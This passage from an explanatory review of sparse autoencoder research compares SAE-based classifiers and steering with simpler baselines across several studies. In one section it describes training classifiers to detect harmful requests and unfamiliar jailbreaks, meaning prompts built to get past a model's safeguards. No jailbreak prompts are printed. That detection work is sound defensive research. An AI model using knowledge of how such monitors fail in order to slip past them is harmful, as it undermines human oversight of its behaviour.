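Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained classifiers on up to 128 SAE latents and compared them with classifiers trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. They expected the latents to help most when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, since a few meaningful variables should be easier to learn from than thousands of arbitrary ones. But giving a researcher the option of using SAE classifiers didn't improve average performance in these conditions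 or in ordinary ones.

The SAE classifiers' success depended heavily on the comparison. When they and the classifiers trained on raw activations both used only the last token, the SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE classifiers could use every token, they won on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation classifiers also had a good method for using every token. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

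They also compared eight SAE architectures published between 2023 and 2024. The newer ones had improved on reconstruction loss, but they were only slightly better for classification, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. The post concludes that reconstruction loss may not be a good guide to performance on practical tasks.

Smith and colleagues found similar results in 2025 on a task more relevant to safety, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. The test also included requests that look harmful but aren't, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request. A linear classifier on the raw activations of a Gemma 2 model had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. No single latent did as well. Classifiers that combined about 20 latents fitted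 the training data but were clearly worse than the linear classifier on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

They also trained the linear classifier on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the raw activations. Performance fell by only 0.002 on held-out requests of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on the new data. The SAE had therefore failed to reproduce information about harmful intent that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests. Testing only on familiar requests would have made the reconstructions seem to contain everything relevant.

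These results are better evidence about whether SAEs are useful than about whether they recover the model's concepts. Smith and colleagues note that "harmful intent" may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to detect it. They are also no longer sure that a perfect SAE should beat a linear classifier on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise think that the model's true variables might offer only a mild advantage. An SAE's failure in such a comparison is therefore weak evidence that its latents are wrong. Smith and colleagues still decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing their own results and the scarcity of clear successes.

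*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods for steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used 500 concepts for each task, taken from existing descriptions of SAE latents. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a method couldn't score well by filling the answer with words related to the concept until it stopped making sense.

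Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs weren't competitive at detecting concepts either. A much simpler method, subtracting the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it, did better. The detection test included difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense, such as "sentence" in a grammar book for a concept about criminal sentences.

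Part of the poor steering result may come from the choice of latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and nearly matched the performance of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, on the same benchmark. The SAEs apparently contained latents that were more useful for steering than their original descriptions suggested. But finding them required labelled data, and researchers with labelled data can also use the simpler methods.

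### Features as suggestions

The methods that beat SAEs in these tests all require the user to specify a concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most valuable when nobody knows which concept to specify. For example, Movva and colleagues looked for properties of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. They trained an SAE on numerical summaries of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

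Such a study doesn't need the latent to be accurate, because once researchers have a description, they can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A "legal text" latent that misses 40% of legal texts can still suggest that legal topics affect engagement, and researchers can then check this with a direct count. Peng and colleagues contrast this with detection and steering, where an unreliable feature directly makes the result worse.

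The same approach works for questions about the model itself. Peng and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on a model that was writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, although the word appeared only at the end of the second. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, which the researchers then confirmed with interventions.

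This is a good defense of SAEs, but later testing catches only some of their errors. Testing can reject a bad hypothesis, but it cannot reveal a concept for which no latent formed. Searching through many latents also turns up chance correlations. If 10,000 latents have nothing to do with engagement, about 500 will still pass a test at the usual 5% level, so researchers need to test the selected hypotheses on new data.

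SAEs have also helped researchers find errors in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests in their data, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear classifier that later beat the SAE. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that often seemed to be right where it conflicted with the labels. Three language models then voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their votes contradicted about a quarter of the labels. An ordinary linear classifier also identified the mislabelled sentences, so the SAE wasn't necessary there. But Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the problem in their own data using linear classifiers alone.

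How accurate a feature has to be depends on what people want to do with it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs the concepts only up to an invertible linear mixture, that steering needs the right group of directions, and that editing one piece of knowledge needs each concept separately. The rotated dictionary for "French" and "legal" illustrates the difference. If its three latents are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the strength of "French" is exactly

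(z₁ + z₂ − z₃)/√2

so a linear classifier can detect French perfectly, although none of the latents stands for it. But changing any one of these latents also changes how legal the text is, so nobody can use a single latent to make a text less French while leaving its legal content as it was.
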